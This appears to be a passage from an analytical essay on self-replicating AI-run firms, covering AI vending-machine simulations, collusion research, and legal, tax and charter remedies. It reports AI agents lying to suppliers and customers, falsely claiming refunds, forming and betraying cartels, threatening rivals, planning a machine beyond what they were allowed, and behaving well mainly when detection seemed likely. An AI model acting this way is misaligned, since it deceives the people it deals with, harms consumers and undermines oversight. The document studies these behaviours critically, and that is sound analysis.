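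Neither company's description includes earnings. The boldest claim comes from supporters of a digital token called TIBBIR. According to Sci-Tech Today's promotional account, an AI agent set up a company on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and now runs the company and its finances with no person involved. The evidence is a post on X about a demonstration, and the account includes no customer names or revenue figures. Even if the claim is true, the agent started its own first company, not a descendant of an existing one.

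Tokens also allow an agent to raise money from speculators before it has sold anything, so it might pay for its computing, and even for copies of itself, without a single customer. Selection would then favour agents that are good at exciting investors, as it does in Blume and Easley's model when investors hold mistaken beliefs. An agent's solvency is therefore poor evidence that it has lived on earnings, and there is no good evidence yet that any of these agents has supported itself by selling to ordinary customers.

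Claims of autonomy also deserve some suspicion. Early in 2026, huge numbers of AI agents seemed to be acting on their own on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Oreskovic (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlling them, roughly one person for every 88 agents.

### What is missing

The table compares the cases by ability. "With help" means people approve or carry out part of the work, and "claimed" means only the company or its promoters vouch for the ability.

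| Business | Earns more than it costs | Holds money | Makes contracts | Copies its systems | Founds a descendant | Alters a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vending machines | Claimed | With help | With help | No | No | No |
| Andon Market | No | With help | With help | No | No | No |
| Andon's café | No | Apparently | Apparently | No | No | No |
| Skyfall's three businesses | Unclear | Unclear | With help | No | No | Only its own rules |
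| NanoCorp | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Locus Founder | Claimed | Claimed | Unclear | No | No | No |
| TIBBIR's company | Unclear | Claimed | Claimed | No | No | No |

In the last three columns, "no" means that nobody has reported it, not that an attempt failed. No operator seems to have asked its agent to found a second business. The technical work of copying is probably not the main obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at the separate steps of self-replication in simplified tests, and an agent that can open an account with a Swedish wholesaler could presumably rent a server.

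Money is the larger obstacle, at least for shops. Andon Market would need a profit of about $2,800 a month over its three-year lease to fund another shop with a $100,000 budget, but it is losing at least $8,000 a month. A software business might need only a few hundred dollars for a server, a web address and some computing, so a much smaller profit would be enough to start another. The first lineage of self-replicating firms is therefore more likely to sell software or translations than to run shops.

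The vending machines went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in less than a year, which suggests that the gap could close quickly. Part of that progress came from better models, and the rest came from people who added tools, wrote stricter instructions and stepped in when customers fooled Claudius. A descendant could inherit the tools and instructions as files, but it would still need someone to step in unless the next models are harder to fool.

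## How do AI systems behave when told to make money?

In simulated businesses, newer AI agents make far more money than older ones did, and many of them lie to suppliers, withhold refunds or fix prices. A model that is more able to detect deception may also be better at deceiving. The implications for automated firms depend on why the agents cheat. An agent might cheat because its owner told it to make as much money as possible, because its training rewarded whatever sold best, or because rival agents would otherwise take its customers.

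An owner's instruction has little to do with economic selection, since the next owner can give a different one. Training on sales closely resembles selection because it keeps the behaviour that sold well and discards the rest. Competition between agents also resembles it, at least where agents that earn more displace those that earn less. Most of the experiments combine the effects of instruction, training and competition.

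### One vending machine for a year

Andon Labs built its first simulated business, Vending-Bench, to test whether AI models could sustain a long task. According to The Decoder, an agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and had about 2,000 interactions. Agents did better than humans in some runs but drifted into conspiracy theories in others.

The second version has the same starting balance and fee, but the suppliers and customers are harder to deal with. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

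In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs instructs the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and tells it that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end". Profits not yet turned into money don't count, so the benchmark tests cash generation. BusinessDay reports blunter wording in the February 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximise the balance.

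In that test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Opus 4.6 with $8,017. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, finished with $35 in version 4.3 and $10,537 in version 4.7. These are averages of five or six runs per model.

Part of the improvement came from trusting people less. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the older GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also bought soda at $2.40 a can.

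According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month from them alone. It was also buying from competitors, but the claim got it a 40 percent price cut. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* adds that it lied to a customer about having processed a refund. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. Those savings were a small part of its $8,017 balance, so the lies to suppliers were probably worth more.

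Later models told similar lies. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, which cut the cost by about a quarter. In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and claimed that its last distributor had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, also kept goods that its suppliers had never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

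Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. This misconduct matters most for firms that reproduce, because a descendant that received the notes would inherit the policy.

All of this happened in runs with no competitors, so competition between agents cannot explain it. The instruction to make money might explain it, but so might the models' earlier training. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models trained in environments that rewarded misbehaviour want to misbehave but do not want to think of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses.

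The design of the simulation also makes some kinds of cheating unusually profitable. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week, but Andon does not list the machine's reputation among them. If reputation has no effect, a refund only reduces profit. Moravec expected companies that live for centuries to protect their reputations, but the simulated business ends after a year, so the agent has no customers to lose after that.

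### Rivals on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

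The July 2026 round had three contestants: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew they were dealing with other AIs but not which ones. They could complain to a management that accepted every complaint but never acted on any. According to the Russian news site Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, 65 cents above the wholesale price. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the cut the next day. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

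Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers keep the agreement, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. When Sol cuts its price by a cent, it sells all 300 and makes $192. When Opus matches the cut, the two make $96 each and the seller that kept the agreement makes nothing. If they keep undercutting each other by a cent a day, the margin is gone in about two months.

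Competition pushes agents both to fix prices and to break the agreement. Opus 5 did both, proposing or joining cartels in all six of its arena games and breaking 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although it was allowed only one. This would have been growth rather than reproduction, but no one had asked it to expand.

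Opus 5 still did not win. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. It also notes that Anthropic had just called Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models. Anthropic's assessment and these results could both be right, since a model can be honest in most conversations and still lie when its only goal is to increase its bank balance.

An earlier comparison gives better evidence of how common cartels are. Andon ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 12 times each in other business simulations. Fable formed cartels in nine of its runs and Opus in four. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus did, but a larger fraction of its emails proposed coordination, so the number of emails doesn't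 fully explain the gap.

In the arena, Fable 5 was the only model that started cartels, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 joined when invited, and GPT-5.5, which never joined, beat both of them. A seller outside a cartel benefits when the members raise their prices, because it can undercut them without breaking a promise. Selection by income might therefore favour agents that let others collude and charge slightly less over those most eager to collude.

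### Training on what sells

The agents in Vending-Bench pursue money because they are instructed to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained language models to win over simulated audiences in contests between sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and the models became more successful and less honest.

| Contest | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
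| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

A 188.6 percent rise in disinformation means nearly three times as much, but how much that matters depends on the starting level. If one post in a hundred contained disinformation at first, about three in a hundred would afterwards. If one in five did at first, more than half would afterwards.

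In *Moloch's Bargain*, deception rose even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. An owner in Vending-Bench could hope to fix the problem by rewriting the goal, but here the models already had the right instruction, and training on success weakened its effect. An automated firm that keeps retraining its sales agents on their own results could make them more deceptive in the same way, even while its written instructions still put honesty first.

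Small gains like these could add up in a population of firms. Suppose that firms with more deceptive pitches sell 6.3 percent more and therefore start 6.3 percent more descendant firms in each generation. If the two groups began in equal numbers, the more deceptive firms would outnumber the others by two to one after about 11 generations and by a hundred to one after about 75, or a little over six years if each generation lasts a month.

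This calculation assumes that deception causes the extra sales, which the results do not establish. Two traits can increase together without one causing the other, as with the heavy fairy-wren nestlings. More enthusiastic pitches might sell better and also contain more exaggeration, in which case a firm could perhaps keep the enthusiasm and check the facts. A simulated audience also never uses what it buys. A real customer who discovers that a waterproof coat leaks can return it and warn her friends, so the most deceptive pitch may do worse over several years than on the first day.

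Still, this experiment is the closest of these to economic selection. The optimisation rewarded winning, and deception increased even though nobody asked for it. Markets could make firms more deceptive in much the same way wherever customers cannot check what they are told, as with Plover's medical manuals.

### Fixing prices without an agreement

The cartels in the arena were easy to detect because the agents wrote to each other about them. Pricing software can keep prices high without any messages, as seems to have happened at the German petrol stations. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on this back to the automated traders of the 1990s. By 2016, automatic pricing programs were widespread on Amazon's marketplace. In simulations where independent learning programs kept prices high, the stability of those prices depended on how quickly each program could respond and what it could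 observe.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, studies whether language models collude when they set prices. A language model doesn't need the thousands of rounds of trial and error that older programs did to learn that high prices can benefit every seller, because its training data already includes descriptions of cartels.

In another experiment from 2024, which *Institutional AI* describes and tries to replicate, language models ran firms that could each produce several goods. The firms sought profit and could remember earlier rounds but could not communicate. They sold their goods in a Cournot market, in which each firm decides how much to make and the total quantity determines the price. Over repeated rounds, the firms divided the market, each specialising in particular goods.

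Two firms can earn more by each taking one market than by competing in both. Suppose there are two goods, production costs nothing, and each good's price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both firms compete in both goods, each makes 4 units of each good, the price is $4, and each firm earns $32 a round. If each firm makes a different good, its most profitable choice is to make 6 units, which sell for $6 each and earn it $36 a round. Buyers then get 6 units of each good instead of 8 and pay 50 percent more per unit.

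A firm could cheat by also making 3 units of its rival's good, which would bring in an extra $9. But if the rival remembers this and goes back to competing, both firms earn $4 less in every later round, and the cheat is worse off after three of them. The division therefore depends on memory. The better records that helped Claudius make money in Anthropic's office would also help a firm remember which rivals had stayed out of its market.

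Language models tend to fix prices more directly when they can talk to each other. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports eight-round auctions between three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Every model tested used the messaging channel to negotiate minimum prices and enforce them. But the experiment included no sellers with a scripted strategy for comparison, so it is hard to know how much this raised prices.

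A newer concern is that sellers may be able to harm consumers without coordinating with other sellers. *Institutional AI* cites work from 2026 in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The two strategies reinforced each other and left consumers worse off, without any agreement. Shopping agents would be especially easy to exploit if they all ran on one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines further questions that arise when sellers use a mixture of models.

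The models in these pricing experiments receive a profit goal and face rivals. The rivals create the opportunity to collude, since a seller with no competitors can simply charge the monopoly price.

### Would the same agents cheat in a real business?

Many of the models in Vending-Bench realised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Lying to an imaginary wholesaler may be no worse than bankrupting a friend in Monopoly, so it may not show that a model would behave dangerously in a real business. The AI ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News that models have gone from a confused, dreamy state to having a good grasp of their situation, so simulated tests will probably become harder to interpret.

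Lukas Petersson, the Andon co-founder, answers that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models can. A model that wrongly decides a real customer is imaginary could treat her as Fable proposed to. Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 wondering whether another agent might report it for collusion, and sometimes declining to collude because doing so was probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had declined because it thought collusion was wrong. An agent that behaves well only when it expects punishment is likely to do harm where the harm is hard to detect.

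Fable 5's refusals fit this pattern. It would lie and fix prices, but it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easy an offence is to detect than on how serious it is. Andon also warns against reading too much into one evaluation, and developers may simply train models more firmly to refuse insurance fraud.

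Experience with real customers has so far been the opposite of the test results. The AI chief executive of Anthropic's office vending business usually approved lenient treatment for them. But those customers argued back, and the agent ran on an older model than most of the agents tested. The people, the model or the instructions could explain the difference.

The prompts may also invite ruthlessness. An employee whose boss says he will judge her "solely" on her bank balance might reasonably conclude that he does not want her to give refunds. But models given the same goal behaved very differently. Andon reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and that the competing prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real. The instruction alone is therefore not enough to make a model cheat. It may still be necessary, but Vending-Bench does not test this because it varies the model rather than the goal. A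 test could run the same model with a goal that mentions honesty, once alone and once against rivals.

Human firms cheat too. Buyers bluff about rival offers every day, and people formed cartels long before there were computers. No human managers ran the same simulated business, so nobody can say whether AI agents lie more than people would. But a person who fixes prices can go to prison in the United States, whereas the arena's management did nothing. AI firms also differ because they can be copies of each other. Some of a thousand human managers would refuse to lie to suppliers, but firms that all run copies of Opus 5.5 could all come up with the same false discount.

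### The price of honesty

If lying is what makes an agent rich, the most honest models should be poor. Vending-Bench does not show this.

| Model | Average balance, alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival offers, ignored valid refund requests |
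| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive, like Opus 4.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Astra is the best evidence that an agent can pursue a purely financial goal, succeed at it and tell the truth. But Astra is also a very capable model and might have earned more by lying, so its success does not prove that honesty never reduces profit. Opus 5.5 saved money each time a supplier believed one of its invented quotes.

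Opus 4.8 dropped nearly all the deception of earlier Claude models, apart from some price-fixing, and earned much less than they had. Most of the shortfall came from incompetence. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when Andon reduced its reasoning, which had been filling up its memory. The only weakness that honesty might explain was in negotiation, where Opus 4.7 got prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that difference could come from bluffing and some from ordinary skill.

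Opus 5.5 showed clearer restraint in the arena. In four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, it considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. It finished with an average of $8,094, just ahead of Grok and well behind Sol's $10,530. Neither of those models colluded either, so an offer from Opus might not have led to a cartel, and its restraint may have cost it little money. Opus 5 had joined cartels in every game, so the change shows that a developer's next model can lose one profitable bad habit while keeping others.

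Such improvements will spread only if people choose the better-behaved models. An owner who looked only at money would find it hard to choose between Astra and GPT-6 Sol. Astra's average balance was $1,087 higher, but running it for a simulated year cost $706 more in fees, and results vary by about $1,000. A modest change in the price of computing could decide whether such an owner picks the model that lies or the one that doesn't.

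## Can law, taxes and company charters keep such firms beneficial?

An owner who cares only about profit will pick the model that lies whenever lying is profitable. Governments and courts can make lying less profitable. They have some power over even a fully automated firm, because it depends on the law in several ways.

Tern's legal personality lets it own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. If Tern fails, its creditors can take the company's assets, but limited liability protects Ines's house. Property law stops other people from taking its servers. If customers refuse to pay the $40,000 they owe, a court can make them. A state that provides these benefits can attach conditions, but they will bind Tern only if it can't get the same benefits on easier terms elsewhere.

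### A company with nobody in it

An obvious condition is that a human being must be in charge, and the law already half requires this. American statutes generally insist that a corporation's directors be human, but they let one company manage another if the managed company is a limited liability company (LLC), a looser form that many small businesses use. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks an LLC can do without people altogether. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed an LLC with no members as a legal home for programs that, like Maxwell's StorJ, would earn and spend their own bitcoins. (Members are an LLC's owners.)

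The method gives a program control of a legal person without making the program itself a legal person. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. She has it adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, which requires the company to do whatever the program decides. She transfers the program and its computers to the company, then resigns.

Matthew Scherer, who writes on law and AI, objected to the last step in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", which he read to mean that a company stops being an LLC once it has no members. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answered that a definition cannot override a statute's working rules, and that New York's rules allow an LLC to survive for a time without members. This does not show that an LLC can survive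 indefinitely without them, so Scherer may be right about some states.

It may not matter much, because a founder can get the same result in other ways. She can set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both. Or she can pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and write an operating agreement that nobody can change without the consent of 990 of them. Bayern suggests paying 20 of them in advance to vote no on everything, although 11 would be enough to block a change. She could also lie about who the members are, since nobody routinely checks.

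Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, found all this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) also doubted Bayern's reading of the statutes but accepted that the pair of LLCs would work. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because they have no bodies for the police to arrest. He did not think legislatures could stop them, because a company can do business nearly anywhere while the law of the place where it registered governs its internal affairs. Governments compete to demand little of companies because they earn money from registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. He describes an experiment in which researchers asked 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries, for an anonymous company. Almost half did not ask for proper identification.

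LoPucki concludes from this that the law of company formation can hardly regulate anything. That may be true, but governments can also regulate companies through other laws. A company registered in Delaware still has to obey German safety rules when it sells in Germany, and Bayern agrees that his memberless companies would face outside regulation like any others. A country could require every company that sells to its residents or rents computers on its territory to name a human responsible for it. LoPucki expects constitutional objections to such rules in the United States, including the ban on states obstructing interstate commerce, but that ban does not apply to Congress.

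Several American states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have since passed laws that deny legal personality to AI systems. These laws may do little to stop Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the program is its property. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern says that new laws in Vermont and Wyoming, by contrast, come close to giving his techniques a safe harbor.

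The United States has also changed its position on making companies disclose their owners. LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill requiring companies to report the people behind them had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress did pass such a law at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Even if every company reported, the names would prove little unless someone checked that those people exist and really make the decisions.

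### Making the firm pay for harm

Unlike rules about who controls a firm, liability changes what the firm earns by behaving badly. In the translation example, a quick firm generates $60,000 a year and a careful one $30,000. Suppose a quick firm's errors do $50,000 of harm to patients in an average year. If it has to pay for all of that harm, it keeps only $10,000, and the careful firms start more descendants whether or not the quick firm cares about patients.

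But the patients have to discover that a bad translation hurt them, and then prove it. If they recover half the harm, the quick firm pays $25,000, keeps $35,000 and is still ahead. It would fall behind only if patients recovered more than 60 percent of the harm, or if courts awarded extra damages to make up for the injuries that nobody traces.

Limited liability creates a bigger gap. The same average harm of $50,000 might come from a 1 percent chance each year of a $5 million disaster. If Plover has only $60,000 when disaster strikes, the victims get at most that and Plover closes, so the risk costs Plover an average of $600 a year. A parent firm could put all its dangerous work into descendants with almost no money and start new ones as they fail. People have long used this tactic. In the 1960s, a New York taxi owner divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, so that anyone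 his drivers injured would have to sue a company that owned hardly anything.

One remedy is to make shareholders pay for the harm their company does. Susan Watson, a law professor at the University of Auckland, points out that companies have been artificial persons for centuries, so putting AI on the board changes less than it seems to. In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, she accepts that shareholders should not have to repay a company's lenders, but asks why the same protection should cover the harm a company does, since shareholders launch it and keep it going. If Ines had to pay for Plover's disasters, she would want Tern to make Plover check its translations. However, she might also sell her shares to somebody with no assets, and a company with no members has no owner to sue.

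Arbel (2026) tries to solve this with a new legal form, the "A-corp", which AI systems run and people own. Having a human owner gives victims someone to sue. The form is also meant to address the problem that punishing an AI system may have no effect if it consists of many copies that come and go. An A-corp would own the computing power and other resources its AI systems need, so the systems in control would have a reason to share power only with others that have the same goals. The company would then come to behave like a single agent that avoids fines to protect its resources. This is plausible for a rich A-corp but not for one with $60,000, so the proposal would need to require minimum capital or insurance. An insurer that had to cover Plover would charge at least $50,000 a year on average if it understood the risk, and it would have its own reasons to inspect the translations.

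A government can set a price in advance on harm that officials can measure, such as a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide. A firm that cares only about cash will respond to that price at least as reliably as one run by humans, but it will also look for anything harmful that the government has not priced. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 study in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that governments will always miss some harms, and that cleaning up a harm can cost far more than preventing it, as when a company burns coal and someone then has to remove the pollution from the air.

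### Rules for a family of firms

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to make serving customers more profitable than trapping them. Fines have to be large to do that. In the earlier example, where two firms divided two goods between them, each earned an extra $4 a round, or $400 over 100 rounds. If the authorities caught a quarter of such arrangements, they would have to fine each firm they caught more than $1,600 to make dividing the market unprofitable.

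Those two firms also never communicated. American law punishes agreements between rivals, but generally not rivals who separately work out that high prices benefit them both. A regulator can try to prove that two pricing programs had something like an agreement, or it can forbid certain kinds of program, but both are harder than proving a cartel exists from its members' emails.

Descendant firms create another loophole. Since 1984, American courts have treated a parent and a company it wholly owns as a single firm, so agreements between them don't count as conspiracy. Tern and Plover may therefore agree on their prices, and so may a thousand descendants if Tern wholly owns them all. Merger review would not catch this because Tern founds its descendants instead of buying them. Only the rules on monopolies would apply, and a regulator would have to add up the whole lineage's sales to detect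 a monopoly. Tern could hide the monopoly better by selling outsiders a few shares in each descendant, but that would weaken its claim that they are all one firm.

Stronger competition law could protect customers by breaking up a dominant firm, but this would also restore the competition that pushes firms to cut whatever customers cannot see. If Critch is right that boards want to keep supervising their AI systems but are afraid to do so unless their competitors do too, governments should require this supervision of every firm or allow the boards to agree on it.

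### Taxing firms that can leave

A government can tax a firm without proving that anyone did wrong. If it takes 25 percent of Tern's $100,000 profit and divides it among citizens, those who own no shares get something from the automated economy, even if the firm doesn't mean well or serve human customers.

Such a tax also slows the firm's growth. A firm that earns 40 percent a year on its capital and reinvests it all grows 29-fold in ten years. If a quarter of its profit goes to tax, it grows 14-fold. An identical firm that moves to a country with no tax will be twice as big after a decade and may have founded twice as many descendants. Competition can therefore favour firms that are good at avoiding tax, a weakness Moravec partly saw in his own plan.

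Governments can make it harder for firms to avoid tax by relocating if they tax things that firms cannot move abroad, such as land, power stations and sales to local customers. A sales tax would raise little if firms mostly traded with one another and sold hardly anything to people, but they would still pay taxes on the land and electricity they used.

How a tax treats investment matters as much as its rate. Many countries let companies deduct some of their investment from their taxable profit, because investment usually makes everyone richer later. If Tern could deduct the full cost of founding descendants and spent $80,000 of its $100,000 annual profit on them, it would pay tax only on the remaining $20,000. If a firm and all its descendants spent their entire profits on founding more descendants, the government would never collect any tax from them, just as shareholders never receive dividends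 from a firm that always reinvests all its profit.

A government could avoid waiting by taking shares. Suppose the law gives a public trust 20 percent of every new company and the parent keeps the rest. The public would own 20 percent of Plover. It would own 36 percent of Plover's descendant, 20 percent directly and 16 percent through Plover, and by the fifth generation it would own about two-thirds. Dilution, which worked against Ines when outside funds invested in each generation, would work in the public's favour here. Shares are worth little if the firms never pay dividends, so the trust would need the power to demand them. Firms would also have an even stronger reason to found their descendants abroad.

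They would also have a reason to lobby. If a tax costs an industry $10 billion a year, a $100 million campaign that halves it returns fifty times its cost in the first year. In a competitive industry, each firm has an incentive to let the others pay for the campaign, but a lineage that made up most of the industry would gain enough to pay for it alone. American companies have had a constitutional right to spend on elections since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010. LoPucki thinks a company with no humans in control would probably share that right and could use it anonymously, including in a debate about whether such companies should exist.

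### Can a charter hold a firm to its purpose?

A company's founders can also bind it to a purpose other than profit through its governing documents. Hart and Zingales expected public companies to lose such purposes through what they called amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share more than the market price for a clean company because the company could earn more by polluting. A shareholder might happily give up $10 to prevent the pollution. But refusing to sell her one share among millions wouldn't prevent it, so she sells, and the other shareholders do the same. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore have the company pollute before a bidder appears.

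OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions by limiting their shareholders' power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created for-profit companies to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its investors' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust with no financial stake was due to elect three of Anthropic's five directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose who serves next. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and its larger stockholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this odd because stockholders have no reason to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

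The same study argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The study calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders", because the company cannot function without them and they hold a share of its future profits.

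A fully automated firm would have no employees to threaten it. Its suppliers of computing power could still pressure it, perhaps more than Microsoft could pressure OpenAI, because the firm would need little else to run. Replacing the staff with AI systems would not guarantee loyalty to the charter either. A charter is an instruction, and El and Zou's sales agents followed their instructions less closely after being trained on what sold.

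Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn of nearly the opposite danger. They study "guardians", people who decide how much profit a company should sacrifice for its mission but do not answer to its investors. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give guardians a majority on the subsidiary's board. This worked, at least in public, for two decades. Then in 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream forever, which was the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

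Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's attempt to protect the mission nearly destroyed the company and apparently ended with some of its most safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible competitors. Anthropic has avoided this so far. Fried and Reiter suggest that one reason may be a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders dismiss the guardians. But this also makes the guardians less able to resist the stockholders.

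Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail, and co-author Jesse Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of these disputes. The argument's most useful point for automated firms, which does not depend on the number of cases, is that if one company gives up a profitable line of business for its mission, companies without guardians will rush to take it over. So a charter that forbids the most profitable way of working probably could not survive competition for long unless the law forbade that way of working for every company.

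The conflict between guardians and investors also disappears when there are no investors. Fried and Reiter mention Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies and have no outside shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research that found foundation-owned companies to be relatively profitable. An automated firm that funded its descendants from its own earnings could also work this way, as long as somebody gave it a good purpose and enough money to start.

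Bayern's memberless company would be one way to do it. LoPucki, who mostly expects criminals and terrorists to use the method, grants that a philanthropist might trust a program more than a charity, since charities often ignore their donors' instructions. But making a company impossible to amend preserves its founder's mistakes along with the ideals. If the founder of the textbook firm had misjudged which languages children needed, no member could correct the error.

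### Would governments still want to regulate?

All these remedies except the charters need a government willing to use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that this willingness would last. States look after their people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced. The need for educated workers and motivated armies pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

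Automation could remove each of these dependencies. A general strike would be catastrophic for a state that gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's work, but a state that gets 5 percent from them and the rest from automated firms could outlast the strike. Human police can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but automated police might not refuse. Politicians might still vote on every law while relying on AI systems to draft it, explain it and predict its effects.

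On this view, taxing firms to pay citizens restores people's incomes but makes them dependent on the state just as the state is becoming less dependent on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this "shifting the burden". It recommends taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but expects them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they will spend to get around it, and countries that give up growth to protect their citizens' influence may lose power to countries that don't.

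But people would still have votes. Pensioners do little paid work and seldom serve in armies, yet governments in rich democracies spend enormous sums on them and fear losing their votes. Governments with oil revenue don't always ignore their citizens either. Norway was already a long-standing democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that people who already have rights may keep them even when the state has less need of their taxes.

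These examples help less than they seem to. Pensioners have children who work, most Norwegians have jobs, and Norway's soldiers and judges are human. No state has ever stopped needing its people entirely, so history can show only that when a state stops needing them in one way, the result need not be disastrous for them.

People would also keep property and could have their own AI systems. A citizen who owns shares can pay for lawyers and campaigns without asking the state for money, which is an argument for giving people shares instead of payments. An AI adviser could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell her how it would affect her. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself proposes AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and Shulman expected governments with honest AI advisers to foresee problems. But these advisers would have the same weaknesses as an AI that Ines hired to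 examine Tern's plans. They might not be loyal, and a lineage of firms that can far outspend citizens on analysing a tax law will probably find the loopholes first.

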